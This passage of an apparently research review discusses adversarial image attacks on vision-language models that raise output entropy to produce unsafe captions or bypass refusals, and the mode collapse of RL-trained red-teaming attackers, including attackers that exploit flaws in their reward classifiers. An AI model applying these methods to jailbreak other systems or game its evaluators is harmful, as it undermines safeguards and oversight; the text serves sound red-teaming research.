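The figures for unsafe captions are harder to reconcile. On Qwen, the corresponding curve shows an increase of about 30 points over clean pictures when the search attacks 20–30% of positions, but only 5 points when it attacks all of them. The table, however, gives 30.1% for EGA on all positions. The token bank can't explain the gap, since it adds nothing once every position is included, and the choice of optimiser made a difference of only about 3 points elsewhere. The benefit of concentrating on uncertain positions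 could therefore be modest or very large, depending on which set of runs is right.

Entropy may also not be the best way to pick the positions. In a separate comparison, a token bank, which is a fixed list of easily changed words, did slightly better than measuring uncertainty in each caption. The token bank alone gave 30.1% unsafe captions, the most uncertain fifth of positions alone gave 28.2%, and the two together gave 34.6%. When He and colleagues attacked one tenth of positions at a time, the most uncertain tenth gave rates of roughly 19–24%. They reported 20–25% for the middle of the range and 10–20% for the least uncertain tenths, so the effect doesn't look sharply concentrated in the most uncertain positions.

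### How a harmless picture gets an unsafe caption

EGA produces unsafe captions even though nothing in its objective refers to harm, and its high error rate alone doesn't explain why. Three attacks without an entropy objective made 88–95% of captions wrong, about as many as EGA's 93–95%, but at most 1.3% of their captions were unsafe.

He and colleagues measured the probability the models gave to a list of words associated with harm. It rose at the attacked positions and stayed higher over the next ten, even though the attack had not selected all of those positions. When they kept the start of an attacked caption but restored the original picture, the model still produced unsafe text more often than normal, though less often than under the full attack. Keeping the altered picture and restoring the original words also reduced the rate substantially. So the picture seems to start the drift,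 and the model's own words help to sustain it. The same compounding spoils text attacks, but here the caption can remain readable while its subject changes.

Results on short answers fit this account. When He and colleagues asked the models questions about text in pictures, EGA's unsafe rates were 18.4–22.6%, lower than for captions. A short answer leaves less room for a harmful change of direction to develop. It also leaves few tokens to select, since the most uncertain fifth of a five-token answer is one token.

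When entropy was raised across the whole answer, greedy decoding gave 34.6% unsafe captions and sampling at a temperature of 0.9 gave 34.2%, so the attack changes the model's most likely caption and doesn't need repeated tries. The first-token objective instead exploits tail behaviour.

It is less clear how harmful the "unsafe" captions are. The judge first applied text rules for explicit content, then used GPT-5 to rate the picture and caption together. GPT-5 was told to choose "unsafe" when a caption was ambiguous and plausibly harmful. The categories included alcohol, tobacco and political persuasion as well as violence. In one printed example, the caption describes a toddler holding a spoon as a costumed figure who appears to be choking, which is disturbing but doesn't give anyone a dangerous ability.

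He and colleagues checked the judge against majority votes by human annotators. About a quarter of the captions it flagged were not unsafe by that standard, and it missed about a third of those that were. The two errors partly cancel out in the overall rate. Two annotators agreed with each other only about as often as the judge agreed with the majority, roughly 83.5% of the time, so the category is vague. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used GPT-4o to label harm and reported unsafe rates of 42–47% for EGA. The change of judge may explain part of the fall to 30.2–38.6%.

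### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't get a target model's gradients can optimise the picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. The other two models wrote unsafe captions for 10.4–16.2% of pictures made with the basic attack. With the token bank the range was 14.2–21.5%, compared with 6.2–11.0% for MIE.

He and colleagues attribute this to forks that different models share. On Qwen, the 15 tokens that the attack changed most easily flipped in 75–96% of cases, and the same tokens flipped at least 70% of the time on the other two models. Transfer was stronger within a family, reaching 24.2% from the 7B to the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5. He and colleagues suggest that this is because related models use the same or very similar image encoders, which turn pixels into the model's internal representation.

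EGA, the entropy attack, was rather bad at causing wrong captions on unseen models. It reduced CIDEr by 0.33–0.42, while XTA, an attack designed for transfer, reduced it by 0.73–0.77 on most unseen models and by 0.81 on one. But EGA produced unsafe captions more often than XTA, for which the rate was at most 0.44%. The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends on whether an evaluator measures caption damage or unsafe content.

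Defences reduced EGA's unsafe rate but did not eliminate it. Averaged over the three models, the rate fell from 36.7% to 19.5% under RTPT, which adjusts the model's prompt for each input, and to 11.5% under SafeDecoding, which changes how the model selects tokens.

### Confusion as the aim

*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, 2025) aims simply to make models answer wrongly. Hoscilowicz and Janicki propose placing altered images on websites, like CAPTCHAs, to stop AI agents from reading the pages. Their attack raises the entropy of the next token after the prompt, averaged over four small open models, two from the Qwen family and two from the LLaVA family. They compute entropy over only the 50 most likely tokens because the full vocabulary made the search unstable and using only five tokens made the images transfer less well.

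This objective also targets only the first token, but it can ruin the whole answer. With no limit on the pixel changes, the attacked models sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. Others reported no image, switched language, or confidently described things that weren't there. Complete breakdown usually came with the highest entropy, and plausible but wrong descriptions came with smaller increases. The damage can extend past the first token because the altered image stays in the input while the model writes the rest of the answer. Without a pixel limit, little of the original picture may survive, whereas a short suffix on a text prompt leaves the request intact.

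Hoscilowicz and Janicki measure success by dividing the entropy under attack by the entropy on the clean image or on an image with random noise, whichever is higher. On the four models they optimised against, the best average ratio was 5.08 with unlimited pixel changes and 2.30 when each pixel could change by at most 1%. Altering only a square patch covering about 9% of the screenshot gave 3.05.

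Transfer was much weaker. Images optimised on two models from one family and tested on a model from the other family reached a best average ratio of 1.65 with unlimited changes and about 1.1 with the 1% limit. Clean images gave entropies below 0.6, so a ratio of 1.65 typically means an entropy of about 1 nat or less, out of a possible 3.9 for 50 tokens.

They also uploaded the images to a public site for comparing chatbots and asked several proprietary models to describe them. When the size of the changes was unlimited, GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro coherently described scenes that weren't there. Gemini 3.0 recognised the image as corruption or noise, and Grok 4 refused to help because it took the image for a jailbreak. Changes too small to see had no effect on any of these models, which described the original web page accurately.

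The proprietary models invented scenes when given a strange image, but the results don't show that entropy was the reason. A model might also invent a scene when shown random noise, and Hoscilowicz and Janicki describe a comparison with noise only for the open models' entropy. The results also aren't evidence about safety training, because the prompt was a harmless request for a description and answers counted whether or not they were harmful.

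### Entropy at the point of refusal

To test compliance with harmful requests separately, He and colleagues ran EGA on two jailbreak benchmarks and report success rates of 76–84% on JailBreakV-28K and 60–63% on SafeBench. The best attack designed for jailbreaking reached 82–85% and 67–71%, respectively. EGA's rates are high for an objective with no target phrase, but the comparison includes no unaltered pictures, so it's unclear how many of the requests would have succeeded without the attack.

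The same group studied jailbreaks directly in a later paper, *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies had found that an image optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model rarely works on another. The paper attributes this mainly to overly restrictive objectives, such as requiring a fixed opening phrase or response pattern. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that refusal behaviour is concentrated at high-entropy tokens, and that non-refusal tokens already have substantial probability among the top candidates before any attack.

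Their attack, UJEM-KL, therefore raises entropy at the tokens that decide whether the model refuses, and holds the remaining low-entropy positions steady to preserve the quality of the answer. The name suggests that it holds them steady by penalising KL divergence from the original distributions. On three vision-language models and two safety benchmarks, UJEM-KL achieved competitive success with white-box access, transferred better to other models, and still worked against representative defences.

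This design addresses a possible reason that Beyer and colleagues' extension to later tokens failed. An objective that rewards entropy everywhere does nothing to preserve grammar, whereas UJEM-KL protects the positions where a wrong token would do the most damage. The explanation for transfer is also plausible. Zhu and colleagues had already found that a fixed phrase suits some text models much better than others, and an attack that only weakens the refusal lets each model comply in its own words.

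The finding of high-entropy refusals is harder to reconcile with the low-entropy refusals of the text models discussed earlier. Perhaps vision-language models refuse less firmly, which would make their refusals easier to overcome, and the attack might gain less against a model that gives its refusal 98% probability. Or the refusal tokens may be uncertain only compared with the rest of the answer.

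Holding the other positions steady could also help a fixed-phrase attack. Attributing the better transfer to entropy would require comparing UJEM-KL with a fixed-phrase attack that also holds those positions steady.

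## Why does a search rewarded only for success keep finding the same attack?

The entropy objectives described so far spread out a target model's answers, but an attacker's prompts can also lose variety. An attacker model rewarded only for success is prone to mode collapse, so its attacks tend to grow more alike as they get better. This comes partly from the objective itself and partly from how training works.

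### The best attack takes everything

Suppose the attacker model writes attack i with probability pᵢ, and this attack earns an average reward of rᵢ. The expected reward is

Σ pᵢ rᵢ.

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest rᵢ. It reaches that value only when all the probability is on the best attack, or on several attacks that tie for best. An attacker that uses a hundred different attacks, each of which works 90% of the time, therefore scores lower than one that repeats a single attack with a 91% success rate.

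Training usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the base model, which here means the attacker before training. If the base model writes attack i with probability uᵢ, the objective becomes

Σ pᵢ rᵢ − b × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / uᵢ),

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the base model and b is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to pᵢ must be the same for every attack, since otherwise moving a little probability from one attack to another would raise the total. So log(pᵢ / uᵢ) equals rᵢ / b plus a constant, and

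pᵢ ∝ uᵢ × exp(rᵢ / b).

If the base model writes three attacks equally often and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the optimum at b = 0.1 gives them 58%, 21% and 21% of the probability. At b = 0.01, the first attack gets 99.99%. The optimum depends on the exponential of the reward divided by b, so with the same reward gap of 0.1, the smaller b makes the first attack about 22,000 times as likely as each of the others, up from just under 3 times.

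*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option with nonzero probability under the base model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. That is true, but the remaining probability can be very small. At b = 0.01, an evaluator who sampled a thousand attacks would probably see neither of the two weaker ones.

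### When the reward is only yes or no

The formula gives a different result if each attack either always works or always fails. This is roughly the case in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, where the classifier's label is the only reward and the target model decodes greedily. As long as the target model stays fixed, a given attack text gets the same reward every time, either 1 or 0.

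If every working attack earns a reward of 1, repeating one of them has the same expected reward as rotating through a thousand. The penalty breaks this tie in favour of variety. Because exp(rᵢ / b) is the same for all working attacks, the optimum is the base model's distribution with the failures almost entirely removed. If the base model wrote one working attack twice as often as another, the ideal trained attacker would too.

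Successful attacks may resemble one another more than attacks in general do, so removing the failures could by itself reduce the variety of attacks somewhat. Any further loss of variety has to come from the learning dynamics.

### Learning from its own samples

An attacker model in training learns only from the attacks it writes. If it writes one successful attack twice as often as another, it is rewarded for that attack twice as often, which makes the attack even more common in the next batch. Attacks it never writes bring no reward, and they become less likely because the probabilities of all attacks must sum to 1.

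Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a simplified learner that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the gradient of expected reward. If r̄ is the current average reward, the odds between two attacks change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄).

For two attacks that both work, this becomes (pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − r̄). It is positive whenever attack i is already more common than attack j, so its lead grows even though neither attack is better.

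The effect can be large. Suppose an attacker chooses among three attacks. One fails and starts with 97% of the probability. The other two work and start with 2% and 1%. Solving the equations gives the following path for these probabilities.

| Success rate | Commoner working attack | Rarer working attack | Failing attack | Odds between the working attacks | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
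| 3% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2 to 1 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 43% | 7% | 50% | 6 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 73% | 7% | 20% | 11 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 97% | 2% | 1% | 50 to 1 | 0.15 |

Entropy rises at first because the attacker uses its usual failing attack less often, which spreads out its attacks. It falls later, as one working attack displaces the other.

Optimising expected reward does not always cause collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable under any algorithm, even when rewards are equal. If every attack succeeds, rᵢ − r̄ is zero and the probabilities stop changing, so the drift depends on failures and slows as they disappear. It also depends on the update rule. Natural-gradient methods, which rescale each step to allow for how common each outcome already is, leave the odds between two equally good attacks unchanged in this simple model. A drift penalty pulls the odds back towards those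 of the base model, though only weakly when b is small. But collapse does occur in practice with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the recent attacker models discussed here. In a grid game with four equally good regions, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for entropy.

Which attack GRPO reinforces also depends heavily on chance. The attacker writes a group of attacks for one request, and each attack's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, a lone success gets a weight of about 3.9, whereas each of eight successes gets 1. An attack with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of such groups. If two rare attacks are equally good, the one that happens to turn up first gets a large boost and is then more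 likely to turn up again.

### From identical prompts to similar ones

Early attacker models collapsed severely. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2-large to write prompts that made a version of GPT-3 produce false statements. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the statement was false with a term for variety among the prompts. Without the variety term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

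Their other experiment, which sought toxic text from GPT-2-xl, had a worse result without the variety term. The attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none drew a toxic completion. With the term, 31% of completions were toxic on average. The argument about the best attack can't explain this failure, because the attacker had settled on prompts that didn't work. It may have stopped exploring before it found any that did, or found text that fooled the classifier used as its reward.

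The problem also occurs with newer models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attacker and target models in alternation and found that the variety of attacks tended to collapse under GRPO. Two recent techniques for preventing this didn't solve it. The researchers' reward was graded and included a separate score for the quality of the attack prompt, so a richer reward does not necessarily prevent the collapse.

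*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reproduces the effect with a success-only reward. In each of three runs, the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, received 24 updates, and the target model, Phi-4-mini, was updated after every two of them. The experiment measured variety by how far apart eight attacks written for each of 26 requests lay in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. By the end of the three runs, this spread had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt worked against the original Phi-4-mini rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

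In two of the three runs, spread rose before it declined. In one, it reached 1.41 times its starting value after the first update and stayed above the starting value for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 times its starting value after the second update. In the third, it was near its starting value at first and then fell. Spread also rises and then falls in the toy case, but there it peaks when about half the attacks work, whereas these peaks came while successes were still rare. Noise in the first few updates is at least as likely to explain the early rises as the effect seen in the toy case.

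The final spread figures are probably a little too low and too certain, because the runs were stopped after a low reading. The plan counted an attacker as narrowed only if its attacks still worked and the whole confidence interval for its spread was below 0.75. All three runs failed this test after 8 and 16 updates and passed it after 24. The decision to stop there was partly about budget, but it came after interim results at update 22 had put all three intervals below 0.75. Spread also fluctuates from one update to the next, and in one run it rose from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two updates. The downward trend doesn't depend on the stopping point. In every run, spread had a correlation of about −0.9 with the number of updates and ended below its starting level on at least 22 of the 25 requests that allowed a comparison.

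Near-duplicates made up 13–21% of the final attacks, up from less than 5%. That is far from the 61 identical prompts of 2023, so "the same attack" would be an exaggeration here too. One run ended with 79% of its successes in a single family, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals, while another still had four families with at least 17% each.

### Tracing the cause

One possible cause is the target model, which might leave the attacker with fewer options as it learns to refuse attacks that worked before. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training one attacker against a target model that never changed. Tava also trained another attacker at half the learning rate to test whether oversized updates were the cause. The table gives each attacker's spread relative to its spread at the start, and the share of its attacks that worked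 against the original target model.

| Training | Spread, 12 updates | Spread, 24 updates | Success, 12 updates | Success, 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Target model fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Target model also learns, half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker also narrowed its range of attacks against a fixed target model, and did so sooner. Updating the target model seems to delay collapse, perhaps because it keeps lowering the reward for whichever attack is becoming dominant. Halving the attacker's learning rate also delayed collapse, but by less than the table suggests, since the attacker with the lower rate was less successful at every stage.

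Each row is a single run, and runs vary a lot early on. After two updates with identical settings, the first two attackers already differed in spread by 0.16. So the exact length of the delay is uncertain, but the search can clearly narrow even when the target model stays fixed.

Tava then compared the successful attacks with all the attacks written at the same time. In the three earlier runs, the successful ones were closer together at all 72 updates. Over the first three updates of each run, their spread was 73%, 77% and 87% of the whole batch's. Dropping failures alone would therefore reduce variety, and on these figures it could account for between a third and three-quarters of the final decline. The estimate is rough because the first batches contained only 40 to 82 successes out of 1,536 attacks.

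Feedback seems to explain the rest. Attacks that most resembled a success from the previous batch worked 10–15 percentage points more often than other attacks on the same request, whether or not the target model had just changed. In the run where the target model also learned, the share of attacks that began with the most common four-word opening rose from 7–16% at updates 7 to 11 to 83–88% at updates 21 to 24. Yet late in training, attacks with other openings still worked 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the most common one.

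Dropping failures can't explain how a 10-point advantage leads to such dominance, since it would multiply the favourite's odds by only 62/52, or about 1.2. One explanation is the growing lead described by Sinha and colleagues. Another is that the attacker can choose an opening more reliably than it can choose the exact wording that makes an attack work. Training then favours openings by their average success rate, so a yes/no reward behaves like a graded one. With the penalty weight of 0.005 used in these runs, a 10-point advantage multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. GRPO rescales rewards, so the number isn't exact, but a penalty that small does almost nothing to limit the favourite.

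Tava does not claim to have proved that the reward is the cause. The study never changed the reward, and it didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. As an indirect check, it tested whether families over-represented among the successes grew at the next update, as they should if success drives the next batch. The correlation was weak in the three earlier runs (−0.01 to 0.15) and stronger in the three newer ones (0.30 to 0.65). Families may be too coarse a category for this check, since in one run they became more evenly balanced while the attacks within each family grew more alike.

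### Attackers that improved and stayed varied

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be the opposite pattern, in which the trained attackers that succeeded more often also produced more diverse successful attacks. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as an attacker, with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for badly formatted output. Their best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model.

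The untrained model was still slightly more diverse on average than the best trained ones, so training reduced variety somewhat here too. The positive relation holds between different trained attackers, whereas Tava followed single attackers over time, so both findings can be true. The evidence for the positive relation is also weak, because it compares only the best attacker for each of three training targets, all from single runs, and two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six.

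The loss was most likely so small because the variety came from outside the attacker. For each goal, another language model wrote up to 100 specific examples and 20 ways of disguising a request, and every prompt to the attacker contained one example and one disguise. An attacker that follows these instructions will produce varied attacks even if it always responds to a given prompt in the same way. Following them closely may also make its attacks work better, which would explain why success and diversity rose together. Tava's attacker, by contrast, received only the request and had to choose its own strategy.

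The seeded prompts also weaken the feedback. Padmakumar and colleagues went through their 36,220 training prompts at most three times, while Tava's attackers returned to the same 96 requests at each of 24 updates. An attack that gets ahead on one prompt has little chance to extend its lead if that prompt rarely returns, although a tactic that works across many prompts could still spread.

Measuring only successful attacks probably also hides part of the loss of diversity. If an untrained attacker's successes are already more alike than its attacks in general, as Tava found, comparing successes before and after training misses the narrowing that comes from dropping failures.

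An earlier experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues fits the idea that the prompts supplied the variety. When they trained an attacker on a single goal, with an automatic detector as the reward, it typically wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited the detector's flaws. For malware, it learned to ask vaguely for a script, because the detector counted any code as a success. The experiment changed both the reward and the range of prompts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

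## How can difference from earlier attacks be built into the reward?

The attacker model trained by Padmakumar and colleagues stayed varied mostly because its instructions were varied. The alternative is to reward difference directly, by adding a term to the reward that is high when an attack is unlike certain other attacks. The main designs date from 2023 and 2024 and differ mostly in which attacks they compare against. They were tested on models that are now old, so their success rates are only of historical interest.

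### Distance from the rest of the batch

Casper and colleagues, whose attacker model collapsed without a variety term, compared each prompt with the others in the same training batch. In outline, the reward for prompt xᵢ is

r(xᵢ) = h(yᵢ) + c × average over j ≠ i of [1 − cos(e(xᵢ), e(xⱼ))].

Here h(yᵢ) is a classifier's confidence that the answer yᵢ is harmful, e(x) is an embedding of the prompt x, cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 when they point the same way), and c is a weight. The cosine term compares prompts rather than answers, using the target model's internal representations of them. GPT-3's API didn't expose its internal states, so a separate text encoder supplied the embeddings for that target.

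The term prevented the worst collapse, but Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse. In one of their two runs against GPT-3, every prompt they printed was about Republicans accusing someone.

Rewarding the average distance between prompts in a batch might stop helping early. Suppose a batch is divided evenly among k kinds of prompt, with distance d between any two kinds and no distance within a kind. The average distance is about d × (1 − 1/k). This is half of the maximum with two kinds and 90% with ten, so going from ten kinds to a hundred adds only another 9%. The reward also doesn't depend on earlier batches, so the same ten prompts could fill every batch without lowering it.

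### Novelty against everything written so far

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added that memory. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.) They borrowed the idea from work on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't met before. With their weights filled in, the reward is

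R(y) + G(x) + 1.0 × B_words(x) + 1.0 × B_meaning(x) − 0.01 × log π(x | z) − 0.001 × log [π(x | z) / π₀(x | z)].

- R(y) is the probability, according to a classifier, that the target model's answer is toxic.
- G(x) is minus the probability that the prompt is gibberish. Hong and colleagues used this term only for targets that follow instructions.
- B_words(x) is minus the overlap in short word sequences between the prompt and all earlier prompts.
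- B_meaning(x) is minus the average cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of all earlier prompts.
- π(x | z) is the probability that the attacker model writes x when given the text z, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The last term is the usual penalty for drift.

The term −log π(x | z) is an entropy bonus, because its average is the entropy of the attacker model's output. The objectives of Beyer and colleagues and of He and colleagues raise a different quantity, the entropy of the target model's answers.

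The bonus is also weaker than it looks. If b is the weight of the drift penalty, e that of the entropy bonus and uᵢ the probability of attack i before training, then for a fixed reward rᵢ the optimum is

pᵢ ∝ uᵢ^(b/(b+e)) × exp(rᵢ / (b+e)).

With b = 0.001 and e = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 still makes one attack about 9,000 times as likely as another. But the exponent on uᵢ falls to 1/11, so a fluent sentence that the untrained model writes a million times as often as a piece of nonsense keeps an advantage of only 3.5 to 1. This is a good reason to add a separate check for gibberish.

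The experiments support this. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording, whereas the two novelty terms increased both. Sampling the attacker at a temperature of 2.0 increased variety, but much less than the novelty terms did. A heavier drift penalty also increased variety but made attacks less successful.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 with 137 million parameters as the attacker. They compared curiosity-driven training with success-only training, a reward for varied answers, and two methods that prompt the attacker without training it. Against a GPT-2 model that continues film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic answers as the other trained attackers and wrote more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it also drew a larger number of toxic answers than the attacker trained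 only for success. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring helps when working attacks are hard to find.

They also report 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with safety training. If that run produced 40,000 prompts, as the other instruction-following runs did, the success rate was about 0.5%. Sixteen people working in five-minute sessions wrote 100 prompts in total, none of which drew a toxic answer.

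The four examples in the main text make this result look doubtful, though. All four prompts are harmless questions, and the answers are confused but polite objections, such as that a child cannot do anything for a parent. The classifier gave these answers toxicity scores between 51% and 94%, so some of the 196 successes, perhaps many, are classifier errors.

### Varied prompts and varied answers

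One of the baselines rewards variety among the target model's answers instead of among the prompts. Hong and colleagues attribute this reward to Casper and colleagues, whose 2023 paper describes distances between prompts. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing variety in prompts with variety in answers, but it doesn't test the method in the 2023 paper.

When the target is Dolly, eight of the nine printed prompts from the answer-variety attacker ask practically the same question, and Dolly answers it differently each time. Because Dolly's answers are sampled, a single open-ended question can produce plenty of variety, so the reward doesn't encourage the attacker to find another. The nine prompts from the curiosity-driven attacker all differ, although most are about sex.

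Very different prompts can also get similar answers. The four harmless questions to Llama 2 have almost nothing in common, yet every answer thanks the user and then objects in nearly the same words. These are a few examples that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often each case occurs, only that either kind of variety can occur without the other.

### Success as a constraint

In Hong's reward, an attack that already works can still earn more by drawing a more toxic answer. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, a method they first released in 2024, argue that the difference between toxicity scores of 0.83 and 0.96 hardly matters to someone collecting weaknesses. They therefore turn success into a requirement:

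maximise the average of N(x), subject to: average toxicity score ≥ τ.

N(x) contains the novelty terms, the entropy bonus and the drift penalty. A similar constraint limits gibberish. To solve the problem, the training adds the constraint to the reward with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

average of N(x) + λ × (average toxicity score − τ).

After each batch, λ changes according to

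λ ← λ × exp[0.2 × λ × (τ − average toxicity score)],

leaving aside momentum and an upper limit. If τ is 0.7, λ is 1 and a batch averages 0.5, the weight rises by 4%. If the batch averages 0.8, the weight falls by 2%, and novelty counts for relatively more in the next update.

This rule is looser than treating all sufficiently toxic answers alike. For a given λ, an answer scored 0.96 still earns 0.13 × λ more reward than one scored 0.83. The constraint also applies to the average, so the attacker can use some attempts on novel prompts that fail, as long as other attempts score high enough to compensate.

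Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty term to average similarity over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts, instead of all of them. The average over all earlier prompts becomes less informative as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 100,000 prompts and finds one whose similarity to all of them is zero. After the attacker writes that prompt 10,000 more times, its average similarity to the history is still only 0.09. The word-overlap term penalises exact copies but has less effect on rewordings. When the average covers only the 16 most similar prompts, 16 near-copies are enough to bring the novelty reward close to its minimum.

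The main experiment used GPT2-alpaca as both attacker and target and ran each setting three times, with about half a million attacks per run. In the table, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 are the weights of the toxicity score in Hong's reward, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are the values of τ. The last column uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many meaningfully different prompts a set contains.

| Reward | Success | Variety of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score for meaning |
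|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Hong, 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Hong, 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Hong, 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| Prompting only | 0.1% | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

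Most of the improvement over success-only training comes from adding a novelty reward. Hong's reward raises the average distance in meaning from 0.031 to 0.360 at a nearly equal success rate. DiveR-CT adds less. Its advantage in average distance is within the noise of three runs, but its advantage in the Vendi score is more convincing, at two to three standard errors for each pair of settings.

The constraint seems to matter more than the nearest neighbours. At τ = 0.7, a version that kept the comparison with the whole history had a Vendi score of 0.117, most of the way from 0.084 to 0.123. Adding only the nearest neighbours to Hong's reward gave a score of 0.102, compared with 0.083 for the run with the closest success rate.

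Giving up the last few points of toxicity may also make the attacker exploit the judge less. Zhao and colleagues scored the same attacks with a second classifier not used in training. The success-only attacker's rate dropped sharply, and DiveR-CT kept a higher rate than Hong's reward at each level of success.

Against the safety-trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Hong's reward with its default weight lost much of its success, while DiveR-CT's constraint kept its success rate higher. But the judge is again a problem, because it received answers of at most 20 tokens and gave some plain refusals by Llama 3 toxicity scores of 64–83%. DiveR-CT's published examples of success against the two models are mostly requests for sarcasm or jokes, which drew harmless replies. The attacker may therefore have met the constraint partly because of the judge's errors.

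### Goals first, then style

With a novelty term, one attacker model must find both new subjects and new ways of attacking. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) separates these tasks. A language model first produces thousands of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing collection of attacks. Each goal comes with an example attack, which usually fails, and a yes/no question for a judge, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise.

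The attacker then makes several attempts at one goal, five during training, and each time learns whether the last attempt worked. The reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length.

R_success comes from the judge. R_example rewards similarity to the example attack and applies only to the first attempt, while R_difference applies only to later ones. R_length reduces the reward for long attacks by up to half.

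Multiplying the success and novelty scores, instead of adding them, makes it harder for an attacker to make up for low success with high novelty. An attack with a success score of 0.1 and a novelty score of 1 beats one with 0.5 on both if the scores are added (1.1 to 1.0), but loses if they are multiplied (0.1 to 0.25).

Difference is measured against the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal:

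R_difference = 1 − max over t of cos(s(p_T), s(p_t)),

where p_T is the new attack, p_t is an earlier one, and s(p) is the part of an attack's embedding that reflects style. To obtain s(p), Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of all example attacks in the batch, find the directions that these span, and remove those directions from the attack's embedding. Attempts at one goal necessarily share a subject. Without this step, the attacker could look more novel by drifting away from the goal. During training, the score is also rescaled within each batch.

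The split should help because no single attack is then best for every goal. An attack that makes the target model urge exercise earns no reward when the goal is to make it link to a particular website. This works only if the reward depends on the goal, and the two experiments differ in whether it does.

Both experiments used GPT-4 Turbo as the target and attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. One concerned indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's output make the model do something the user didn't ask for. Its only measure of success was the goal's own question. The other concerned jailbreaks, and its R_success was the average of the score on the goal's question and a general moderation score. The table gives averages over ten attempts per unseen goal and, for trained attackers, over three runs.

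| Task | Reward | Success | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Prompting only | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Jailbreak | Success-only | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Jailbreak | Curiosity-driven | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Jailbreak | Goals and examples | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Jailbreak | The same, plus difference | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
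| Jailbreak | The same, plus difference in style | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |
| Injection | Prompting only | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Injection | Goals and examples | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Injection | The same, plus difference | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Injection | The same, plus difference in style | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

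For injections, goals and examples alone keep the attacks nearly as varied as prompting does. The difference term adds little to average variety, although Beutel and colleagues report that variety grows from one attempt to the next. For jailbreaks, the style-difference term has a clearer effect, raising style variety from 0.31 to 0.48.

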